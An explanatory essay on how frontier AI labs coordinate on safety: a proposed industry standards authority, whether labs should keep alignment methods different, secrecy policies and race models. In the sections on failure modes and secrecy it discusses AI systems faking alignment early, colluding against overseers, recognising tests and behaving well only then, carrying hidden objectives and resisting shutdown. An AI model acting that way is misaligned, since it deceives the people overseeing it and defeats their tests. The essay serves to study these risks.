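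This may explain why, while AI companies were lobbying for an exemption, OpenAI's Chris Lehane could say that the company needed no waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google. Exchanging findings and writing standards are much easier to defend than a joint slowdown. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also thinks labs have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests, and his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes. No exemption or new guidance for AI safety appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. That is a serious obstacle to a coordinated pause, but the Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks for more than a year without an exemption. If they aren't exchanging alignment methods too, antitrust law is probably not the only reason.

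### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want to go beyond exchanging warnings and set common standards. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

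His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private body that oversees stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from the law, which requires most brokers to join, and from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that supervises it.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs had begun discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing on 12 September. They first wanted the body to have federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to that end, but it did not win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority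 for Frontier AI*. The labs then decided to go ahead without the government.

The fullest account of the plan is *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of The Information's reporting. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and decide what qualifications independent auditors need. It would also turn the labs' existing voluntary promises into specific standards. For example, if a lab has promised to test its models thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, the Authority might specify which capabilities to test for, how often, and who has to see the results.

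The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but part of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complicated models. The group also had not settled who would belong. It did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models reached a capability threshold set by the Authority.

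On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and strong internal controls, and as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The commitments are voluntary, but the six companies will need auditors to meet them, and someone has to decide who is qualified. The Authority hopes to take on that job, among others.

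The labs do not appear to have announced the Authority's launch by early December 2026, and nobody has said publicly what it could do to a company that broke its rules. The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement, because a broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business, whereas an AI lab that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models.

### One way of testing for everybody

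Common standards would let customers and governments compare models from different labs and make it harder for a careless lab to choose an easy test. They could also cause every lab to overlook the same problem.

Suppose three labs have models with the same hidden flaw, and that a good test has a 90% chance of finding it. If the labs use three different tests, whose misses are statistically independent, the probability that all three labs miss the flaw is

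0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. If all of them use the same test and it gives the same result each time, the probability is 0.1, which is a hundred times higher.

But the common test also has an advantage. With three different tests, the probability that at least one lab misses the flaw is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271,

compared with 0.1 for the common test. On average 0.3 flawed models get through either way. The common test makes it likelier that every lab fails, and the separate tests make it likelier that some lab does. The labs can do better than either by using different tests and telling each other what they find. Provided that a lab which hears about the flaw can then detect it in its own model, the flaw gets through only when all three tests miss it, and that happens one time in a thousand.

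The real danger may be greater than these figures suggest, because a lab that needs a certificate before it can release a product will adjust the model until it gets one. The adjustments may fix the problem or only hide it from the test, as happened with several of the remedies that Dubiński and colleagues checked. A standards body also has a reason to keep its test the same, since changing it makes this year's results hard to compare with last year's. That gives labs more time to fit their models to the test.

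These outcomes are avoidable. A standard can state what a lab must show, such as that its model does not sabotage users' work, and let an auditor choose how to check. It can also serve as a minimum, leaving labs free to run further tests, although a safety team with a deadline will probably do the compulsory ones first. The Authority could accredit auditors who disagree about methods, or it could train them all from one manual.

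Governments that want to help face the same choice between sharing and independence. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offered to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and said it did not want to impose requirements. Even voluntary advice can make labs more alike if it comes from a respected body that tests most of their models, because following it is the safest choice for a manager who may later have to explain an accident.

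### Objections to self-regulation

The companies that would write the standards would also have to meet them. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but for him "the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

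A safety rule can harm competition unintentionally. If compulsory tests cost $20 million, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, but a smaller one may have to give up building the model. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that the Authority will shut out developers of open models in particular. This would also matter for safety, because a developer that never gets started can't contribute a different method, and the companies left would be the ones that wrote the tests.

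A second worry is that the Authority will be too soft on its founders. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has criticised it too, as Stan reports. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up another institution. Stricter standards would do more to keep people safe but would also keep out more small rivals. A badly designed body could both exclude small rivals and be too soft on its founders, by requiring a lot of expensive paperwork but imposing few consequences on a founder that fails.

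The companies answer partly that they asked for government oversight and did not get it. According to 李, the White House plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. Hassabis's argument about money is practical, because a public agency would struggle to match the salaries and computing power of the labs it was testing. Not everyone outside the companies wants an agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House.

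These are fair reasons for starting without the government, but they don't meet Gomez's objection, which is about who takes part. The labs could partly meet it by giving smaller developers and outside researchers a say in which tests the Authority requires. People who build models differently would also be more likely to notice what the founders' tests leave out.

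## The case for keeping labs' alignment methods different

Nobody knows which of today's alignment methods will still work on much more capable models. If every lab relies on the same one and it stops working, none will have an alternative ready.

Suppose that Alder, Birch and a third lab, Cedar, all train their models with RLHF. The models eventually become so persuasive that human raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, so training at all three labs rewards both. Their safety tests depend on similar raters, so the results look fine, and each lab is reassured that the other two see nothing wrong either. If Birch had spent those years on interpretability instead, its researchers might have noticed the problem, and the other labs would have had another approach to draw on.

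There are three arguments for keeping labs' alignment methods different. Different methods may fail under different conditions. Labs that try different methods have more chances of finding one that works. And a flawed method that everyone uses gives everyone false confidence. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and some are better supported than others.

### Who argues for it

Few people argue that labs should deliberately keep their methods different. The clearest call to do so is *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. The post argues that people are too complicated for any one mathematical theory to capture everything they value. One theory might cover 90% of what matters, a second might bring the total to 95%, and a third to 97%. The author admits that these percentages are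 invented, but uses them to illustrate that a second theory may add more than further work on the first.

The post proposes that labs coordinate so that they don't all settle on the theory each judges best on its own. Labs could easily converge without copying each other, since sensible people with the same evidence tend to pick the same favourite. The author suggests concentrating on five to seven established theories at most. Although the author is the clearest advocate of difference between labs, a reply to a reader explains that labs would exchange or publish their methods once these were mature, so that each lab could apply several to its own AI.

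Most other writers value variety only in passing, or want it somewhere other than between labs. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls for "way more uncorrelated approaches", but it is about the whole research field, and it describes the approaches of several newer groups, including Anthropic, as correlated with each other. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that each lab build many AIs with different values, which would put the variety inside every lab. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) want developers to use different kinds of methods on the same model, and they also want more open model weights and shared databases of known failures. None of these works argues that labs should hide their methods from each other.

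### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Researchers have done little to study whether different methods fail under different conditions. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all promised defence in depth in published documents, according to Foom's *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor like safety lack*. But Leonard Dung told the magazine that "there has not been much systematic thinking" about what that means. He and Florian Mai attempt a systematic analysis in their paper.

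Dung and Mai chose seven techniques that shape a model through its training or design, and left out monitoring and evaluations. Three of them are RLHF, AI feedback based on a written constitution, and representation engineering. The other four are:

- Weak-to-strong training: a supervisor less capable than the model trains it directly, in the hope that the model will learn what the supervisor was getting at and outperform them. Experiments have found this effect on some tasks but not all.
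- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. This relies on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood.
- Iterated amplification: a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then uses the combined result to train a stronger AI, and repeats the process.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty, but doesn't act in the world to pursue goals.

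They then chose seven conditions that might defeat many techniques at once:

- The developer is unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax.
- AI capabilities become extreme, or jump suddenly.
- Models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- AI systems collude against the people overseeing them.
- Something in training sets off emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
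- Models draw dangerous lessons from alignment training, for example by behaving well only in situations that resemble it.

For each of the 49 combinations, Dung and Mai judged whether the condition could make the technique fail, based on how the technique works and what researchers had already found. They reasoned, for example, that collusion between AIs can't undermine RLHF, because the feedback comes directly from people, but could undermine AI feedback, because the model giving the feedback might cooperate with the model in training. In the table below, "yes" means they thought the condition could defeat the technique.

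| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capabilities | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Answers hard to judge | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
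| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same failure modes, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai explain that all three fit into the usual way of building a language model, in which a lab first trains it on a lot of text and then adjusts its behaviour, so they share its weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but they are so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that labs may refuse to use them.

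This is a reason to doubt that competition will produce useful variety. If Alder uses RLHF, Birch uses AI feedback and Cedar uses weak-to-strong training, five of the seven conditions could still make all three methods fail. Companies have the least commercial reason to choose the methods that would add the most protection. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue them.

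### How far to trust the table

Dung and Mai ran no experiments, and they call their theoretical analysis highly exploratory. Some of their judgements are little more than informed guesses. For instance, they say nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the models in the original emergent misalignment study were trained with AI feedback. They put "yes" in that cell of their table because AI feedback resembles RLHF closely enough that it would probably have the same problem.

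The choice of failure modes also affects the result. Dung and Mai chose general ones, which by definition can affect many techniques, so they were likely to find a good deal of overlap. A list of narrower weaknesses would have made the techniques look more different.

Some of the overlap may not be real, because the column on capabilities combines two conditions, very high ability and sudden jumps in ability. RLHF fails when models become too capable for people to judge, however gradually that happens. AI feedback may keep working if progress is gradual, but fail if a new model is suddenly far ahead of the one that evaluates it. Both techniques get a "yes", although a steady rise in capabilities might make only RLHF fail.

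The table may understate the failure modes of iterated amplification. It marks the method as free of deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that AIs trained this way may be prone to both. Adding both would give it four failure modes, compared with two for representation engineering, which requires far fewer resources.

There is a little experimental evidence from work on jailbreaks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises a test of seven jailbreak defences on one model. The defences failed together more often than independent ones would, mostly because some attacks were difficult for all of them. Jailbreak defence is a different problem from alignment, but this result is a reason not to assume that different alignment methods would fail independently.

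A little overlap can destroy most of the benefit of having many safeguards. Take Dung and Mai's ten safeguards, which all fail together only one time in ten billion if they are independent. Now suppose that one situation in a hundred defeats all ten, and that they fail independently the rest of the time. To keep each safeguard's overall failure rate at one in ten, its rate in the remaining situations must be 1/11. The probability that all ten fail is

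0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about one in a hundred. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared weakness, and adding another ten safeguards with the same weakness would make practically no difference.

This is why Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer an unusual technique to a more reliable one. Suppose a lab's existing method fails 10% of the time. If the lab adds a second method that fails 5% of the time, and only when the first also fails, both will fail together 5% of the time. If it instead adds a method that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, both will fail together only 2% of the time.

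It is harder to keep defences independent of one another against an intelligent opponent. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) argues for combining many techniques, but concedes that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI might break them all at once. Its partial answer is that the AI would not know exactly which defences people had put in place.

### One system with many safeguards, or many systems

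Labs release separate systems, so using different methods doesn't give anyone the protection of several safeguards on one model. Dung and Mai favour using debate and representation engineering together, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. When the two methods protect the same model, dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that could defeat both. But if Alder uses only debate and Birch uses only representation engineering, five conditions could defeat the method protecting Alder's model, and two could defeat the method protecting Birch's.

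The variety helps Alder's users only because Alder can later add Birch's method to its own. Dung and Mai recommend keeping methods in reserve in case conditions change. For instance, if models began to resist being shut down, another training method that made this less likely would help. Five labs might each maintain one expensive method, though a single lab probably wouldn't maintain all five just in case.

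A reserve is less useful if labs can't switch to it quickly. RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering are fairly easy to combine, because a lab can apply them to a model that has already learned most of its abilities. Debate and iterated amplification depend on a model learning its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process. Scientist AI needs a new design and training from scratch. If Alder discovered a serious flaw in RLHF a month before a release, it might be able to add Birch's interpretability checks, but it couldn't rebuild the model as a Scientist AI. Except for representation engineering, the methods with the most unusual failure modes also seem the hardest to borrow.

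Variety in alignment methods could also help if one lab's AI defended people against another's. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposed that a network of non-profit labs in several democracies build such defensive AIs. If one lab accidentally created a dangerous AI, the others would have AIs at least as capable to oppose it. The labs would keep their defensive methods from the public but share their progress with each other. Bengio thinks this sharing is essential because otherwise one lab might get so far ahead that nobody could stop its AI. But if the labs all used the same flawed alignment method, the defensive AIs might be dangerous too, so his plan would work best if the labs shared their advances without all training their AIs the same way.

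King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a similar idea, in which AIs with different goals and values keep each other in check. The researchers gave chatbots different roles and tried to push them towards extreme positions with provocative questions. Commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but also harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. Open models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views. We can learn something from this about how chatbots argue, but not much about whether one AI could stop another from carrying out a cyberattack.

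### More chances of finding a method that works

The argument from several chances doesn't require labs to stack their methods, but it does require them to copy success. Suppose that five labs each try a different method, and that each method has an independent 20% chance of working on very capable models. The probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

If all five labs use the same method, the probability that at least one of them has a working method is only 0.2. On average, one lab in five ends up with a working method whether the labs use the same method or different ones. Variety makes it much more likely that at least one lab finds a method the others can copy. If they never copy it, because the successful lab keeps it secret or the others don't recognise that it works, variety makes the average lab no safer.

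Labs working on the same method could also improve it. Suppose five labs together could raise its chance of success from 20% to 50%. Using five different methods would still be better if the labs eventually shared what worked, because five independent methods with a 20% chance each have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. Without sharing, using the improved method would be better, because an average of two and a half labs would have a method that worked, instead of one. Keeping methods different therefore makes most sense as a temporary arrangement, in which labs explore separately and later adopt what succeeds. Models of scientific communities may help to show how much contact labs can have in the meantime without all drifting towards the same idea.

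The labs also need time to copy a success before a failure does irreversible harm. *The polarity problem* compares a single superintelligent AI that has a 10% chance of being aligned with a large population of them, of which 10% are aligned. It suggests that people would probably be better off with the population, because some of the AIs would be on their side. But it isn't obvious that this minority would win against the misaligned 90%. Variety makes it more likely that some lab succeeds, but also that some lab fails, which is a serious drawback if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* make the opposite recommendation, that researchers should turn their approaches into best practices that developers can widely adopt, because for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model".

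### What several developers add

Having several labs also has benefits even if they use similar methods. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Forethought argues that competition can encourage safety as well as haste. Rival developers have reasons to examine each other's systems, to publish safety research to look more responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

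If labs merged into one project, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Forethought is particularly worried about secret loyalties, where someone builds an AI that covertly serves a small group. A rival lab's researchers might discover this, whereas colleagues inside a single project might miss it or have reasons to keep quiet. Merging might also reduce innovation.

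These points support keeping the organisations independent more than they support keeping their methods different. Alder's staff can examine Birch's model, and would want to find flaws in it, even if both labs use RLHF. One of the benefits, that labs publish safety research to look responsible, would tend to make their methods more alike.

Forethought is unsure whether having several projects is safer overall, because competition also gives labs a reason to neglect safety. It guesses that a merger would be harmful, though mainly because it would concentrate too much power, and it presents even this as rough and very uncertain.

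### A flawed method that everybody trusts

The false-confidence argument is about what people believe about a method, as well as whether it works. Reis and La Cava illustrate it with a cleaner who turns on the ceiling light in a room full of insects. Most of the insects run under the sofas, and the cleaner catches the rest. A health inspector then checks the room by the same light and sees none. The inspector would need to shine a torch under the furniture to find them.

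A lab that trains a model to give answers people like, and then tests it by asking people whether they like its answers, learns very little, because training may only have moved the problem to somewhere the test doesn't cover. Reis and La Cava divide alignment methods into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its internal activity, and say that most work uses only one kind. They want developers to check a model with a different method from the one they used to align it. They cite an exercise in which four teams investigated a model with hidden objectives, and one team uncovered them by combining both kinds of method. This approach requires more computation and produces more false alarms, and the results may be hard to interpret when the methods disagree.

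This argument is about a single model, but it also applies between labs. If a lab tests a competitor's model with the same method the competitor used to train it, a good result is weak evidence, even though the lab has every reason to look for faults. When several labs report good results from the same kind of test, the public may think it has several independent confirmations when it has only one.

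Another version of the argument is that sharing a partial solution can make everyone less safe. For example, a lab might develop a method that makes models honest in every situation its researchers can test, but does nothing about a model that only pretends to be honest during training. Even if the method doesn't make models more capable, publishing it could lead managers at other labs to decide that alignment is solved, move their safety researchers to other work and release powerful models sooner. They might be more careful if they knew they had no solution.

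Alder could publish the method together with a clear account of what it doesn't solve. That would help with readers who take the remaining problem seriously, but not with a manager who already thinks deceptive models are science fiction. A better objection to keeping the method private is that critics can't examine it. Outside researchers found hidden weaknesses in inoculation prompting only because they could read about it and test it.

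This version also assumes that labs without a convincing method would slow down. They probably wouldn't slow down much, since they already release increasingly capable models even though researchers openly say that alignment is unsolved. A partial solution is better than none for a lab that will go ahead anyway.

The argument for keeping methods different is stronger for testing models than for training them. Labs become falsely confident in a model when the same blind spot affects both its training and its testing. They can avoid this without giving up a good training method. For example, Birch could adopt Alder's training method and still test the resulting model in its own way.

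## The case for secrecy, and what each lab keeps to itself

Some researchers would withhold safety work because they worry that publishing it could help someone build a more powerful AI or get past a safeguard, or could help a future model recognise a test. These reasons have little to do with keeping labs' methods different. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, named the general idea an "information hazard", a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

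### Safety research that makes AI more capable

The best-known policy of secrecy in alignment research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment theory and doesn't build frontier models. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

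MIRI was looking for a new way to build AI that people could understand and direct from the start. It hoped to replace gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks by making many small adjustments to their internal numbers. Its staff feared that a real advance in understanding alignment might also be an advance in understanding intelligence.

MIRI thought it very difficult to tell in advance whether a new alignment idea would also make AI more capable, and used two examples from mathematics to explain why. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that people know how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers any faster, and MIRI would want to spread an alignment idea of that kind as widely as possible. Probability theory alone can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but the people who developed machine learning relied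 on it heavily. An alignment idea of that kind might make AI more capable years later.

MIRI also thought that secrecy helped its researchers think. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out, in case the ideas became public. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. These are the researchers' own impressions, and they may have felt freer without having better ideas.

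MIRI expected its secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks. The policy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors to fund the work, and other people might spend time discovering the same things. In December 2020 MIRI announced that this line of research had largely failed and that it would move its main effort elsewhere. Hardly anyone outside MIRI had seen the work, so outsiders were mostly unable to say why it had failed or whether part of it was worth saving.

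MIRI conceded that the danger of advancing capabilities matters less if very powerful AI is close, because a new theory would have less time to influence how people build it. That concession matters more now than in 2018, before OpenAI had released GPT-2. The argument for secrecy is also weaker for safety evidence, which rarely shows anyone how to train a more capable model.

Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment, adopted a narrower policy. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) applies only to information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, such as a technique that trains networks faster. The policy also forbids staff from revealing Conjecture's interest in a technique someone else has already published, because that would draw attention to the technique.

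Staff classify each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while a looser group, such as the whole company, may know about a private one. Any new project that could conceivably lead to more capable AI should start as secret. Anyone who intentionally leaks a secret, including a senior manager, loses their job.

These rules make it easier to keep a project secret than to publish it. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the person in charge normally agrees. To publish a private project, every member has to agree, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If a project has five members and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is

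0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

A single cautious person can therefore stop publication, which makes some sense because nobody can take the information back. But the policy also separates teams within the company. Ideally, staff who don't need to know about secret projects shouldn't even know how many exist, so two teams at Conjecture could repeat the same failed experiment without finding out. The policy doesn't require the company to hide an alignment method that has no effect on capabilities.

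### Attackers, future models and customers

A detailed account of a safeguard can help attackers much as a jailbreak can. Suppose Alder's chatbot uses a filter that looks for certain combinations of words in questions about viruses. If Alder publishes the combinations, other labs can copy the filter, but anyone who wants dangerous advice will know which words to avoid. Alder could prevent most of this harm by publishing how it built the filter and keeping the list private.

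Another worry is that future models will learn about their own tests. Labs train models on text from the internet, including research papers. If a paper describes a test for deception and gives the exact prompts, the next model may recognise those prompts and behave well only when it sees them. Text about AI behaviour can affect a model, as Jose and Stastny's artificial documents about cheating did, but they used tens of thousands of documents. A few papers about one test would probably have a much weaker effect.

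Labs can reduce this risk by removing papers about tests from their training data, although a lab can't make its competitors do the same. The designers of a test can also publish the results and keep the questions private, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions measure what the designers think they measure.

The commercial reason for secrecy is that a method that makes a model safer may also make it a better product. But a company can lose money by being too secretive. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations. A lab that forbids publication may therefore lose the people it most wants to hire, and the risk is probably greatest with talented young researchers who aren't yet well known.

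### When knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

Bostrom worries mainly that openness makes the race between labs closer. If a leading lab publishes its code and best ideas, its rivals catch up. The leader then has less time to pause and test its model, and is more likely to lose its lead if it uses a safety method that makes the model slower or weaker.

He makes an exception for safety research. Openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", he writes, as long as it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. It often will to some extent. For example, if a lab reports that its unreleased model has passed a difficult hacking test, its rivals learn how far ahead it is.

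*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how such knowledge could be dangerous. In the model, *n* labs race to build the first very powerful AI. Each lab has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so safety slows it down, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

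Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a lab values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the lab doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no lab would benefit from changing only its own.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any lab is, including their own. All the labs choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one lab lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the lab, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it has also made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*, because that matters only if it wins. The gain and the cost are equal when

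*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and if this comes to more than 1, every lab chooses complete safety.

If each lab knows only its own capability, the weak labs cut safety the most, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. A lab with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. A disaster can then happen only if the winner is fairly weak, which means that all the labs are weak.

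If every lab knows every lab's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second lab and *e* is the enmity between labs. If it chose a higher level, the second lab could cut its own safety, overtake the leader and be better off despite the danger. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.9 allows a safety level of 0.9, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1.

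For two labs, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each lab knows its own | Every lab knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both cases, but a lab can hardly avoid learning how good its own models are, so the more realistic choice is between the last two columns. When the labs are bitter rivals and capability matters a lot, telling each other about their progress raises the risk from 33% to 42%. When they are less hostile and cutting safety has more effect on who wins, the same knowledge lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

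The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, removed it. They modelled two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, in which luck can help the weaker one. If the states' scores after subtracting safety are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

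e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives the first state a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 99% chance if *m* is 10.

In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer in the model than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. It isn't obvious which case describes AI. A lab that is slightly ahead this month may be behind the next, which suggests that small leads don't decide much, but that could change if the first lab to reach some level of capability could use it to extend its lead.

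Both models describe a race in which making an AI safer always reduces its performance. If a lab found a way to make its AI safer without reducing its performance, rivals could use the method without falling behind, so neither model is a reason to hide it. Labs also learn a lot about each other's capabilities by using each other's products, so withholding a safety paper may conceal very little.

Secrecy can also make a race worse by making agreements harder to reach. Armstrong and colleagues note that it interferes with building trust, which labs or states would need to agree to slow down. A leader that never shares anything also can't offer the bargain described in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology.

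### What outsiders lose

Bostrom gives a good reason to think that outside researchers help more with safety than with capability. A developer soon learns whether its AI works, but it can easily fool itself about whether the AI is safe. Customers will complain within a day if Alder's new model is bad at writing code, but everyone at Alder may go on believing that the model wouldn't deceive customers even if it would in some rare situation. People with no stake in the product are more likely to question that belief, as they did when they found hidden triggers in models trained with inoculation prompting.

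Secrecy also makes outsiders less useful. A university researcher might spend a year on a question that a lab has already answered, or test a remedy that the lab has already abandoned. Some have proposed that labs let independent researchers see private work if they sign confidentiality agreements. But academics need to publish, so many of the best-qualified people might refuse.

Withholding a finding may not protect anyone for long, either. If one of the two groups behind inoculation prompting had decided the idea was too dangerous to release, the other would probably have published it.

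### How open the labs are

Nobody can count the alignment results that labs keep secret, but it is possible to count what they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a list of technical papers relevant to extreme risks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled it up to July 2025, and the Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, extended it to the end of May 2026. A panel of experts also graded each company on how openly it shares information. The index covers nine companies, including Mistral, a French developer:

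| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total papers | Grade for sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | B+ |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | B− |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D− |
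| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D− |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 papers. At the pace of the first five months of 2026, Anthropic would publish about 19 papers that year, Google DeepMind about 17 and OpenAI about 12. By this measure the labs don't seem to be growing more secretive, though they may be doing much more research than before and publishing a smaller share of it.

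The count gives a minor result the same weight as a major method. It also leaves out model cards, the documents that companies release with a new model, which often contain test results and failures. Companies can earn credit toward their grades for things other than disclosing safety work, such as answering the Institute's own survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

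A second measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores 13 companies that make large general-purpose models. Stanford University (2025) reported that they averaged 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's average, and that they disclose too little about their training data. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers raised the standard for several of the 100 indicators and scored some companies for the first time.

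This index also covers much more than alignment. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, ten of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact. A lab could lose points for withholding its electricity use even if it published how it trains its models to be honest. The results are a year old and cover models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

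### Anthropic

Anthropic publishes the most safety papers and has the highest grade for sharing information. It has published methods, such as adding descriptions of tools to its safety training, and failures, such as those in its study of reward hacking. It also publishes the constitution that describes how Claude should behave, and its system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins.

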